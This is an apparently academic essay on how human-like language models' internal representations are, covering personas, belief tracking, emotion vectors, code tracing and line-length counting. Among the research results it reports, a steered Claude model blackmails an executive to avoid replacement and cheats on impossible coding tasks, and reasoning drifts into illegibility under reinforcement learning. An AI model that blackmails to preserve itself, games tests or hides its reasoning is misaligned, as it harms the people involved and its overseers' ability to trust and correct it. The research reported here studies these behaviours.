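Studies of models' internals also provide evidence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining, and that adding those early directions to the finished assistant's activity still changes the same traits. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that probes read emotion from models equally well before and after post-training.

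Mistakes such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 are harder to reconcile with a human-like persona. Marks and colleagues compare them to errors that an expert character makes in a novel because the novelist doesn't know better. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because few ordinary mistakes could count against it if human-like behaviour is treated as evidence for the persona and alien behaviour is attributed to the simulator's limitations.

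Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. On the opposite, "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine for simulating characters, and only the characters have goals. On the intermediate "router" view, a simple mechanism chooses which persona to use, and that choice can serve a goal, such as keeping users engaged.

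In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide whether to ask about a harmless probability problem (heads) or request a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many variants of the experiment. The Assistant's preferences can therefore influence text that isn't in the Assistant's voice. This counts against the view that a post-trained model is purely a predictor, but it could be explained either by the network having preferences of its own or by the persona's traits carrying over into other text.

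### Predicting without resembling

Someone can play a character well without being like the character. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse because she might confuse one drinker with another.

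Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people have a shortcut for predicting each other that networks lack. To guess what an angry friend will do, you can let yourself feel a little angry and notice what you want to do. This works because you and your friend have similar brains. A network starts with nothing like a human brain and has to learn about anger from the outside, so they expect it to predict anger without becoming angry. Even where the best way to predict someone is to simulate that person, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the simulation to change the rest of the system.

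This shows that a network doesn't get the shortcut automatically, but it leaves open whether training can build a template. Text contains an enormous number of angry people, and one process that works for all of them may be easier to learn than separate rules for each. The choice of drunkenness as the example also favours the objection, because drunkenness impairs almost everything a person does. An anger-like process that ran only while the network was predicting Nadia's lines need not interfere with its other work.

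Yudkowsky (2023) makes a related distinction in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* between predicting an error and being prone to it. Suppose 30% of writers misspell "definitely". A perfect speller who knew this would give the misspelling a probability of 30%. Text sampled from those predictions would contain the misspelling as often as people's writing does, even though the speller knows the correct spelling. Critics of the distillation argument make the same point when they say that copying errors isn't evidence of copying the thinking behind them.

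Errors are more informative when the training text doesn't contain them. A Python interpreter doesn't make careless slips, so a model predicting its output shouldn't predict any. In one interpreter transcript, the variables a and b started as 3 and 5 and then swapped values. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 correctly predicted that a × b was 15, but predicted that a / b was 1.0. The right answer is about 1.67. Someone who forgot the swap would have said 0.6, so even if the model's error was a careless slip, it wasn't the most obvious human one.

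Yudkowsky also argues that predicting text is harder than being a person. If a web page lists large numbers followed by their prime factors, its author only had to multiply the factors, but a model predicting the page would have to factor the numbers. People also spend hours on text that a model has to predict in a fixed number of steps. He would therefore be surprised if a model solved this different, harder task by thinking as people do.

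But we can't infer much about what a limited network learns from how hard perfect prediction is. If a network can't factor large numbers, training on the list won't teach it to. It has to predict with the computation it has, and copying part of a human process may sometimes be the way that takes the least. Random slips are too unpredictable to be worth modelling in detail, but a consistent mistake has a consistent cause, and a network might predict the mistake best by doing something similar. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that brains, too, predict what the senses will register next. So knowing that a system learned by prediction doesn't settle whether it works like a person.

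### The next line of an angry letter

Nadia's letter to the repair shop begins, "I told you twice not to erase the disk. You erased it, and now you have sent me a bill." A likely next line is "I will not be paying it." A network could predict that line in at least three ways.

The model might look up a learned pattern, such as that complaints about bills are often followed by refusals to pay. It might represent that Nadia thinks the shop wronged her, infer that she is angry and apply a learned theory of how angry people behave. Or it might run a process that plays the causal role of anger. In people, an apparent wrong triggers anger, which lasts for a while, makes excuses less convincing and can affect how they treat someone who wasn't involved. An internal state with these causes and effects would function like anger, whether or not the model felt anything.

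| | Lookup of patterns | Theory of anger | Process that plays anger's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internals | Many separate associations, with no common state for anger | A record that Nadia is angry, which affects predictions about her | A state that changes how the network weighs new information while it lasts |
| Typical errors | Continues the complaint after the facts have changed | Misjudges people who don't fit the theory, such as those who go quiet when angry | Lets the anger last too long or affect unrelated judgements |
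| Generalisation | Poor when the wording or situation is unfamiliar | Good when the theory covers the situation | Good for unfamiliar wrongs, if the network recognises them as wrongs |

Changing the story would help to tell these apart. Suppose Nadia learns halfway through the letter that her brother had asked the shop to erase the disk. A network that relied on familiar patterns would probably keep complaining about the shop. One with a good theory would predict that she directs her anger at her brother and perhaps apologises. A process like anger could also change its target, but some hostility towards the shop might remain.

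The network could then write the manager's reply. If it only has a record that Nadia is angry, the manager should stay calm. If the reply becomes harsher for no reason in the story, the network's state for Nadia's anger has affected the manager too. But a calm reply wouldn't rule out an anger-like process, because the network might run that process only for Nadia. A detailed enough theory, updated after every sentence, would also do much of what such a process does, so the two may differ only in degree.

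It matters more when the character is the Assistant. A model's predictions can't change what Nadia wrote, but when it predicts that the Assistant will refuse a request, the text it produces is the refusal. If the Assistant can run commands, predicting that it will act out of frustration can lead the system to act that way. The model's theory of anger could then affect the Assistant's behaviour as anger affects a person's. Yudkowsky and Soares would still call this a performance, but the theory would be a human-like cause of the system's actions. Their argument is therefore stronger for the people a model predicts than for the character it acts as.

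### What reinforcement learning might change

Any likeness that comes from text could weaken when developers reward something else. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model receives a prompt x, writes some reasoning z and gives an answer y, and a program checks only the answer. The model π then has an expected reward of

Σ π(z | x) π(y* | x, z),

where y* is the correct answer and the sum covers all possible reasoning. Reasoning in plain English and reasoning in a private code earn the same reward if they lead to the correct answer equally often.

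Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such rewards allow a model's language to drift arbitrarily far from human language, measured by KL divergence, while training on fixed examples keeps the drift below a finite limit. They also prove that limiting the drift limits the highest achievable reward. However, a model can drift on this measure just by becoming more certain of its answer, because the highest reward requires complete certainty and people's answers vary. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the proof doesn't require the reasoning itself to change, so it doesn't show that good reasoning must become unreadable.

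In their experiments, when the task required behaviour that couldn't be drawn out of the original model, reinforcement learning made models drift more than training on examples did. Separate runs from the same model on the same data drifted in different ways, so they didn't converge on a shared non-human language.

Larger models show similar signs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers reported in 2025 that the model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that penalising this made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance. Bilingual people also mix languages, so this isn't clearly a departure from human behaviour. Sullivan and Koller also cite a 2025 study by Jose, in which removing illegible passages from the reasoning of frontier models made their performance considerably worse. This suggests that the models were using text that people couldn't understand.

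*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest behavioural evidence. The researchers collected nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and measured how well language models predicted them. Post-trained models almost always did worse than the models they came from. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. For instruction-trained Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the underlying models got better at predicting people. The largest losses were in reasoning and language experiments, possibly because training for correct answers overwrites human rules of thumb.

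These effects are small, and the study doesn't isolate reinforcement learning from other post-training. It also measures prediction, so it shows that post-training moved the models away from human behaviour but doesn't show that the original models thought like people. Not all post-training has this effect. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained on responses from psychology experiments, it predicted people better even on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations.

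Developers may also be able to reward correct answers without losing as much human-likeness. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model both for being correct and for giving answers that a second network can't distinguish from human ones. When a model repairs faulty code, for example, the method should encourage the small, targeted changes a person would make. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary reinforcement learning, with more human-like outputs.

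What happens inside the model is less clear. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any persona, especially in settings unlike anything people have written about. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and their impression is that the persona account did not become less useful, though they did not measure this.

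Reinforcement learning might even strengthen an anger-like process. A coding agent isn't rewarded for understanding Nadia's letter, but it might benefit from a lasting state that makes it change its approach after repeated failures, as frustration can in people. If the network already had a similar state for predicting frustrated characters, training might reuse it. Researchers could test this by giving the same model Nadia's letter and a series of failing programs at several points during reinforcement learning, and checking whether its responses to both come to depend on the same internal state.

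## How do models represent what people believe and feel?

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. One version comes from BigToM, a collection of stories for testing language models. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk without her seeing. Noor still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. If a model is asked what she believes is in the pitcher and answers "almond milk", it has confused her belief with the facts. In the true-belief version, Noor sees the swap, so "almond milk" is correct.

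A model could get both versions right without representing Noor's belief, just by following a rule such as "name the first milk if the character doesn't see the change, and otherwise name the second". *OmniToM* (2026), which tests models on the individual beliefs in a story, objects to scoring only final answers for this reason.

A better test is whether the model can use the belief to predict something else, such as whether Noor will pour the milk or replace it. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) lists results for several older models that had to choose between two options. When a character's belief was false, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 identified the belief 82% of the time but predicted the resulting action only 27% of the time, usually choosing the action that fit facts the character didn't know. GPT-4 scored 98% on beliefs and 81% on actions.

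Researchers can also ask about the coworker, who made the swap and so knows about it. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) does this with stories about moved objects, changing only the name in the final sentence, so that a model that always gives the original location would fail. On the ordinary false-belief stories, accuracy rose with model size in the OLMo 2 family.

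### Early evidence from inside the model

Zhu and colleagues looked for representations of beliefs in Mistral-7B, a small open model. They gave it a story followed by a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk, and recorded the activity of the attention heads in each layer. They then trained two probes on each head, one to predict whether the main character would think the statement was true and the other to predict whether an all-knowing observer would.

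Many attention heads contained the observer's view. For most heads, probes predicted the character's view no better than chance, but for a small group in the middle layers they were more than 80% accurate. Zhu and colleagues then steered the model by adding the probes' directions to the activity of its heads.

| Direction added | Belief from what the character saw: true / false belief | Belief from what the character did: true / false belief |
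|---|---|---|
| None | 95% / 33% | 91% / 22% |
| Random | 97% / 33% | 91% / 19% |
| "The character believes it" | 96% / 30% | 90% / 22% |
| "The character believes it, but it is false" | 85% / 66% | 61% / 44% |

Steering with the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect, even though a probe could read the belief. The combined direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs, but perhaps partly by making the model favor any answer that differs from the facts, which would also explain why accuracy on true beliefs fell. When the model had to infer beliefs from what characters saw, its average accuracy across true and false beliefs still rose from 64% to about 76%. When it had to infer them from actions, the average fell from about 57% to 53%, so steering seems to have changed the model's bias more than its reasoning.

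Bortoletto and others tested whether such representations survive changes to the prompt. According to van Duijn and colleagues, representations of the all-knowing view were stable, but those of other people's beliefs were sensitive to these changes. A probe that works with only one way of presenting a story may have learned something about that presentation.

### How a model looks up a belief

Knowing that an attention head contains a belief doesn't tell us how the model produces its answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the whole process in the 80-layer model Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used very simple stories, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither person knows what the other did. When asked what Bob believes each container holds,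 the model should answer "beer" for the bottle and "unknown" for the cup.

The model uses a method that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, which works like a cloakroom. The attendant pins one half of a numbered ticket to your coat and gives you the other half, so you can find the coat later without carrying it around. In a lookback, the half on the coat is the address, your half is the pointer, and the coat is the payload, the information to be retrieved. This suits a language model because it processes the story before the question, which determines the facts it will need.

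Attention matches the two halves. The model turns the vector at the current token into a query q and the vector at each earlier token into a key k. The weight on an earlier token is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in each of q and k. If q·k/√d is 5 for the token with the matching address and 1 for the only other token, the matching token receives about 98% of the weight.

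To answer the question about Bob and the bottle, the model goes through four steps:

1. It marks Bob as the first character and the bottle as the first object, and Carla and the cup as the second of each. These markers, called ordering IDs, depend on the order of mention and not on the names.
2. It copies the markers to the drinks. The vector at "beer" now contains "first character, first object" as an address and "first drink" as the payload.
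3. The question brings "first character, first object" to the last token before the answer, where it serves as a pointer. Attention finds the matching address at "beer" and retrieves "first drink".
4. "First drink" then serves as a new pointer, which attention uses to retrieve the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues confirmed the last step by copying activity between stories. In the original story, the question was about Carla's cup, so the answer was "coffee", the second drink. In another story, Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. They copied the vector at the last token from the tea story into the original one. The model should then answer "tea" if the vector contained the word itself, or "beer" if it contained only the pointer "first drink". "Beer" is the wrong answer in the original story and doesn't appear in the other.

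Both predictions were correct, but at different layers. Copying the vector from any layer between 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", and copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The "beer" result is especially convincing because few other explanations would predict it. Copying the whole vector also produced the effect, so it didn't depend on searching for a direction that gives the desired answer, which Liu and Chen found could mislead.

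Prakash and colleagues also tested the matching by swapping the ordering IDs at the characters and objects. The swap alone had little effect, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. But when they also held the vectors at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink.

### What changes when one character can see another

Suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob now knows about the coffee, so the answer about the cup should change from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another marker, a visibility ID, at the sentence about who can see whom. The model uses this ID at later tokens to retrieve information about the person being observed.

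Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activity from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't. Copying the vectors of the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied both sets. This is what we'd expect if the two halves of the ticket separate at about layer 24 and the model matches them by layer 31. They think the model retrieves the ordering ID of the observed character, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to establish this.

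The same mechanism appeared in the larger Llama-3.1-405B and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, so it isn't peculiar to one network. But Prakash and colleagues chose models that did well on the task and analysed only stories the models answered correctly. They also stated in the prompt that characters form beliefs only by acting or by seeing others act. In the more natural BigToM stories, including the one about Noor, they found preliminary evidence of the same steps, although the model stored the pointers in different directions.

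The basic lookback isn't specific to beliefs. In a story where nobody sees anyone else, Bob believes the bottle contains what he put in it, so a model could answer correctly with a general method for remembering who did what to which object. It might use something similar to keep track of variables in a program. The visibility lookback is closer to a representation of belief, because it makes the answer depend on what a character could have known.

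### Finding directions for emotions

Emotions are harder to study in this way because stories about them rarely have a single right answer. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "desperate", without using the word or its direct synonyms. They then took the model's average activity for each emotion and subtracted the average over all 171 to remove what the stories had in common, such as being short fiction. Beckmann and colleagues used a similar method for intersections. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues also removed the directions in which activity varied most during emotionally neutral conversations.

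The emotion vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising only the dose, from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers.

The vectors also have a geometry similar to that of people's ratings of emotions. Psychologists have found that these ratings differ mainly in valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Sofroniew and colleagues calculated the two directions along which the 171 vectors varied most. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study, positions along the first direction correlated with people's valence ratings at 0.81, and positions along the second with their arousal ratings at 0.66.

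Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this close match surprising, because they expect a much simpler model of word meanings to produce a similar structure. Like the circle of months, the structure could come from how people use words, so inherited similarity is the natural explanation. The match doesn't show whether the vectors do anything that emotions do.

### What steering with emotions changed

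Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the model's preferences. They asked it to choose between two activities at a time, such as formatting data and helping to defraud elderly people, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, enough to win about 77% of comparisons with an activity that previously had the same score. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points.

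They also used a test in which the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced. It discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. The opposite changes reduced it to zero. (The researchers couldn't use the final version because it recognised the test too often.)

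Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effects didn't depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative. A moderate amount of "angry" made blackmail more common, but a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company and so destroy its leverage, much as furious people sometimes ruin their own plans.

A third test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed. Changing the vector's strength changed how often the model cheated, from about 5% of the time when it was strongly subtracted to about 70% when it was strongly added. In one example, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

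These results bear on whether a model might reuse its representation of frustrated characters when its own programs fail. A vector found in stories about people affected both how the model wrote code and how it treated an executive, which is roughly the kind of broad effect Nayebi had in mind when he compared internal variables to emotions. Steering shows that changing the vector's activity can alter behaviour, but it does not show how much the vector contributes without intervention. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that many other representations are involved.

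### Whose emotion is it?

The same vectors represent the emotions of users, fictional characters and the assistant. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations in which the person and the assistant had different emotions. For each speaker's turns, they calculated one set of vectors for the person's emotions and another for the assistant's.

The vector for the user's anger while the user was speaking was very similar to the vector for the assistant's anger while the assistant was speaking. But the vectors for the other speaker's emotion pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. Replacing the user and assistant with two unnamed people gave nearly the same vectors. The model therefore seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, without reserving special directions for itself.

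The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the model doesn't seem to keep an emotion active all the time. If a story mentions a calm friend and later refers to her as "her", the "calm" vector becomes more active again at that word. The model can look up the emotion when needed, much as it looks up what Bob believes.

Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on conversations in which speakers hid their emotions or talked about something else. It identified the hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated the probe most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations. A lasting state could still exist in a form that this probe can't detect.

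### What models infer about the user

Besides emotions, a model's representation of the user includes age, gender and socioeconomic status, according to work by Chen and others that Sofroniew and colleagues cite. Chen and others could read these attributes from a model's activity and alter its behaviour by changing how it represented them. A model might therefore answer two people differently because of attributes it has inferred, even if neither person mentioned them.

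In the 2026 study of Claude, the representation of emotion changed between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Across eight messages chosen so that the user and the assistant were likely to express different emotions, activity at these two points was only weakly correlated (0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion well (0.87), and the "loving" vector rose at that point for all eight messages. By then, the model is evidently preparing its reply as well as representing the user's emotion.

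Activity during the user's message also reflects more than the user's emotions. The person who took too much Tylenol feels great, but the "terrified" vector becomes active because the model has detected a danger that the user hasn't noticed. Anyone using this vector to monitor users' emotions would wrongly conclude that this person was terrified.

Users can also have false beliefs. Suppose Nadia asks for a command to restore her files from last night's backup, but the backup never finished. A helpful assistant would need to recognize that she thinks it did. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether models take such beliefs into account when they help people. Models generally gave better solutions when they explicitly considered the user's mental state than when they were asked directly for a solution, so they can fail to use what they are able to infer. Most models did better on software and cultural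 topics than on education or personal preferences, perhaps because they had learned enough about the first two to detect a user's mistake.

### How human-like are these representations?

Models represent beliefs and emotions in quite a human-like way. They can distinguish what a character believes from what is true, and they separate emotions that people also separate. Unlike people, who normally experience their own emotions from a single point of view, Claude represents the assistant's emotions the same way it represents anyone else's.

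We have good evidence about the geometry of these representations only for emotions. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that similarity to human judgements can depend on which layer researchers choose and how they measure distance. The choice of layer is less of a concern for emotions, because the arrangement of the emotion vectors was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Zhu and colleagues showed that a model's representations of beliefs can be separated by straight lines, but they didn't compare the distances between them with human judgements.

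We know much less about whether the algorithm is similar. Some neurons in the human prefrontal cortex carry information about other people's beliefs, but that only shows that brains contain the information too. A transformer can directly access the exact activity it produced at any earlier word. People have to rely on memory, and a person who receives terrible news usually stays sad while reading something cheerful. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment on the Claude study from a Stanford neuroscience group, calls it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those of brains.

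Errors are the clearest evidence that models differ from people, at least in older models. Ullman reported in 2023 that language models failed theory-of-mind tasks after trivial changes. For example, suppose the pitcher is glass and has a large label that Noor can read when she returns. She would then know about the almond milk, even though she didn't see the swap. Most adults would notice this, but a model that relies on the words "does not see" would get it wrong. Prakash and colleagues avoided this complication by making every container opaque.

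Later models did much better on standard tests. Sofroniew and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4 performed at or above human level on some theory-of-mind measures, and at adult level on questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Good scores on standard tests don't fully answer Ullman's objection that small changes to the tests can cause failures.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) finds that many apparent failures of theory of mind come from misreading the story or losing track of what happened. For example, a model that loses track of who moved the pitcher will give the wrong answer about Noor even if it can represent mistaken beliefs. When models had a reliable record of the state of the world, the remaining gap in reasoning about beliefs was much smaller than earlier results had suggested.

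This makes the errors more like ours, since people lose track of complicated stories too. But models may lose track sooner. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, object and drink to their stories, the three models they tested could still answer if no character saw another, but none could do so consistently once the story specified who could see whom. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may well succeed. Researchers could give people and current models the same stories, add characters one at a time, and see whether both start to fail at the same point and on the same questions.

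## Are programs and numbers represented as people represent them?

Programs and sums are easier to study than beliefs because every step has one right answer. A researcher can run a program one command at a time and know exactly what a careful reader should keep track of. We also know how schools teach people to add, so we can compare a model's steps, as well as its answers, with those of people.

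### Following a robot through a program

Programmers often work out what code does by tracing it, or following how each line changes the program's state. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a language model does something similar when it learns only from text. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. Their version had an 8 × 8 grid, five commands (move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up), and no loops or conditions.

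Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each one on five random grids. The training text contained the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program, but never the grids in between. They trained a transformer from scratch to predict this text, then gave it new pairs of grids and had it write programs that would turn each starting grid into its final one.

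A fifth of the way through training, the network wrote the same nine commands for every task. It then learned to vary its programs, and only later to write correct ones. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct.

To look for the missing states, Jin and Rinard ran the commands the network had written so far and trained probes to read three facts from its activity: the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it was facing, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe reached a combined accuracy of 63%, and the most powerful probe, a small neural network, reached 82%. During the second half of training, these scores rose closely in step with the share of correct programs.

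However, the network's activity might contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned to carry them out. The usual control, training a probe on random labels, can't rule this out, because a probe that could learn to follow commands would still fail on random labels. Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. Suppose the robot faces east and the program is "move, turn right, move". It normally ends up one square east and one square south of its start. With left and right swapped, it ends up one square north instead of south.

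They left the network's activity unchanged, recalculated the robot's states under the new meanings and trained new probes to read those states from the activity. If the activity encoded only the list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. In a more drastic version, they reassigned all five commands so that, for example, "move" turned the robot left.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
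|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small neural network, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Small neural network, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, which suggests that the network had interpreted some of the commands itself. The drops are hard to compare, though. When left and right are swapped, a powerful probe could read the robot's true path and reflect it, so a small drop doesn't prove that the probe was carrying out the commands. Reassigning every command makes four of the five turn the robot, up from two, which changes how hard its direction is to predict. The linear probe's six-point drop under the left-right swap is probably the clearest evidence, because the robot turns and moves as often as before and a linear probe can do little interpreting of its own.

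Probes could also predict the robot's state two commands ahead, before the network had written them. The best probe was right 77% of the time, but guessing that the state would stay the same was right 76% of the time. For one command ahead, that guess did better than the probe (84% against 79%). This is weak evidence that the network plans its programs.

Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands but not the network's activity, so their experiment doesn't show that the network uses the robot's state to choose its next command. Their programs also had no loops or conditions, which are much of what makes real code hard to trace.

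### How people read code

Programming is too recent for people to have evolved a brain system for it, so they must read code with systems they already had. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant et al., 2020) investigated which systems these are using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The study scanned 24 people reading Python and 19 reading ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. Participants predicted the output of short programs, or solved the same problems written as ordinary sentences.

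Ivanova and colleagues compared two brain systems. The multiple demand system, which includes regions in both hemispheres, becomes active during many kinds of difficult task, such as memorising the positions of squares. The language system responds when people read or hear sentences. The researchers located both systems separately in each participant because their positions vary from person to person.

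For both programming languages, the multiple demand system responded more strongly to code than to the equivalent sentences, while the language system responded more strongly to the sentences. The language system's response to ScratchJr was not reliably stronger than its response to made-up words. It responded somewhat to Python, but English words in the code are unlikely to explain this, because replacing English variable names with Japanese ones made no difference, even for people who knew no Japanese.

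*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion with 15 experienced programmers. The brain regions the programmers used to read code overlapped with those for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics, but were distinct from the language network.

People process code mainly outside the brain's language system, while a language model learns code and prose by the same method. This doesn't establish that models and people represent code differently, because knowing where the brain processes code doesn't tell us which steps it uses. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the language system and the system that processes code might contain similarly organised circuits. They studied only short programs and people with a few years' experience on average, and they leave open whether the language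 system helps people while they are learning to program.

### Comparing brains with code models

Srikant, Lipkin and colleagues (2022), in *Convergent Representations of Computer Programs in Human and Artificial Neural Networks*, used the Python scans from that study to test what information about a program is present in brain activity. For each of the 24 people, they trained linear models to predict properties of a program from activity in one brain system.

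Researchers could use activity in either the brain's multiple demand system or its language system to distinguish code from sentences, identify loops and conditions, and tell whether a program handled text or numbers. They could also estimate how many tokens a program contained and how many steps it would take to run. All these predictions were well above chance. The only property they tested and couldn't decode was whether the variable names were English or Japanese. Activity in the multiple demand system predicted the number of steps better than activity in the language system, which fits the idea that people use the multiple demand system to simulate a program running.

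Activity in visual regions predicted many of these properties about as well, perhaps because features such as loops change the layout of the text on the screen. Srikant and colleagues therefore checked whether the other systems added information beyond that in the visual regions. The multiple demand system added information about control flow (loops and conditions), data type, and the number of tokens and steps. The language system added information only about control flow and the number of tokens.

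Srikant and colleagues then used brain activity to predict the vectors that eight code models produced for the same programs. The models ranged from simple word counts to transformers, and the predictions beat chance for all of them. Beating chance would be good evidence of a shared representation if it required some understanding of code. To check whether it does, they gave every token a random vector and added up the vectors for each program. The sum reflects only which tokens the program uses and how often.

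Brain activity predicted these sums almost as well as it predicted the models' vectors. Activity in the multiple demand system predicted the vectors significantly better than the sums for only three of the eight models, and one of those three merely counted words. The match between brains and code models may therefore depend mostly on the tokens. Srikant and colleagues suggest that their programs were so simple that the tokens indicated the other properties, as the word "for" indicates a loop.

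Programs that contain the same tokens but do different things could separate the two explanations. Starting from x = 3, adding 1 and then doubling gives 8, while doubling and then adding 1 gives 7. The summed token vectors are identical for these two programs, so the sums couldn't explain a match that distinguished the programs. Studies of people writing also need to rule out this explanation. *Stronger Alignment between Brain Activity and LLM Embeddings during Code Writing* (2026) reports that brain activity aligns more closely with language models when people write code than when they write prose.

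### Counting the characters in a line

Much source code has a maximum line length, as do many old emails and court rulings. A model trained on this text has to predict where each line will end. People can see when they are running out of room, but a language model receives only tokens, which vary in length.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. Suppose lines can have up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model therefore has to represent the current length of the line, the limit, and the length of the next word.

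Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity at each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of its variation. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly after the model's first layers (R² = 0.985), so accurate linear prediction doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. The researchers explain the curve as a compromise, because giving every count its own dimension would use up too much of the residual stream, while a single straight line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart.

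They also described the curve with a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder, which found ten features that each respond to a range of counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both were active at a count of 50.

The model uses this representation to predict line breaks. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count had a large effect on its predictions only where a new line came next. Replacing the count within those dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

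The model calculates how much room is left by comparing the count with the line's maximum length, which it represents on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset, so each head responds most strongly when a particular amount of room remains. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate. The model represents the remaining room and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. For example, "aluminum" doesn't fit when it needs nine characters and eight remain.

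Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, neurons in animals such as mice that each fire when the animal is in a particular location. The model learned from text written by people, so it can't have copied this encoding from mice. Independent convergence is a better explanation, since overlapping ranges are a good way to represent a continuous quantity with a limited number of noisy units. The similarity is in how the two systems encode position. The model calculates the position by adding up the lengths of tokens, which has no obvious counterpart in a mouse.

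The features also resemble the human sense of number. People can easily see that 20 dots are more than 10, but not that 120 are more than 110. Psychologists describe this as a compressed number line, on which equal ratios are equally far apart, so 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for larger counts cover wider ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the same is true of biological number perception.

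Wider ranges alone don't show that the model's number line is compressed like the human one. If the model makes a small independent error each time it adds a token's length, its typical error should grow with the square root of the count, doubling between 25 and 100 characters. On the human number line, the error would quadruple over that range. Measuring how fast the model's error grows would help show whether the resemblance goes beyond large counts being harder.

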